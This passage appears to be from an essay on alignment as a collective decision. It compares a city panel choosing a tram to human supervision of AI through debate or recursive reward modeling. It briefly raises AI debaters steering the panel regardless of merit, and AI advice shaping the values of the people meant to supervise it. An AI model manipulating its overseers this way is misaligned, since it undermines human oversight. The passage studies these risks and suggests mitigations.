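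This gives debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling a settled standard to work with, and it gives the people who lose a reason to go along with the result. However, the city gives up the claim to have found the right answer. If 52% of residents favoured the tram, a randomly drawn panel of 101 residents who voted without changing their minds would reject it about a third of the time. People can live with that in a decision procedure, as they do with close elections, though it would be a serious fault in a measuring instrument.

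The usual definition of alignment, that AI systems should act in accordance with human values, leaves open whose values those are. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) analyses the problem using the economic theory of principals and agents, in which one party acts on behalf of another, and rejects the idea that the problem is to determine the "correct" values. UK AISI describes representative democracy as a special case of a weaker party supervising a stronger one.

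A fair procedure can still produce an unfair result. Even a perfectly representative panel might vote to put all the construction noise in the poorest district. Courts and legislatures deal with this through appeals and rights that a majority can't override, and the city could do the same. Those protections are also standards, so people must have agreed on them earlier. That seems acceptable, because societies agree on some things more firmly than on others, and it makes sense to let the firmer agreements limit the rest.

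AI debaters could also steer the panel, since its members would depend on them for much of what they knew. On a question about values, the more skilful debater may win regardless of the merits. Using equally strong debaters and having them swap sides would reduce this risk. Recording members' votes before they talk would also reduce it, because discussion in the 2026 debate experiment made people more confident but no more accurate. A long discussion among residents with something at stake may, but won't necessarily, go better than ten minutes online among strangers.

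Training can take thousands of verdicts, more than a panel of residents can supply in a few weekends. The panel could instead vote on standards for ordinary judges to apply, and the judges could send back cases that the standards don't cover. Any set of standards has gaps, and how often the judges sent cases back would show how large those gaps were.

Treating the verdict as a decision also makes it easier to change. Voudouris and colleagues observe that human values evolve over time, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* treats a changing target as a separate problem from choosing the target and from finding out what people want. A city that thought it had discovered the correct number of years would have no reason to ask again, but a city that had decided on a number could let a new panel vote in ten years. By then, many of the new panel's members may have spent those years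 taking advice from AI systems, and Voudouris and colleagues also ask how such contact changes people's values. The vote alone wouldn't show how much of the panel's opinion had come from the systems it was supposed to supervise.
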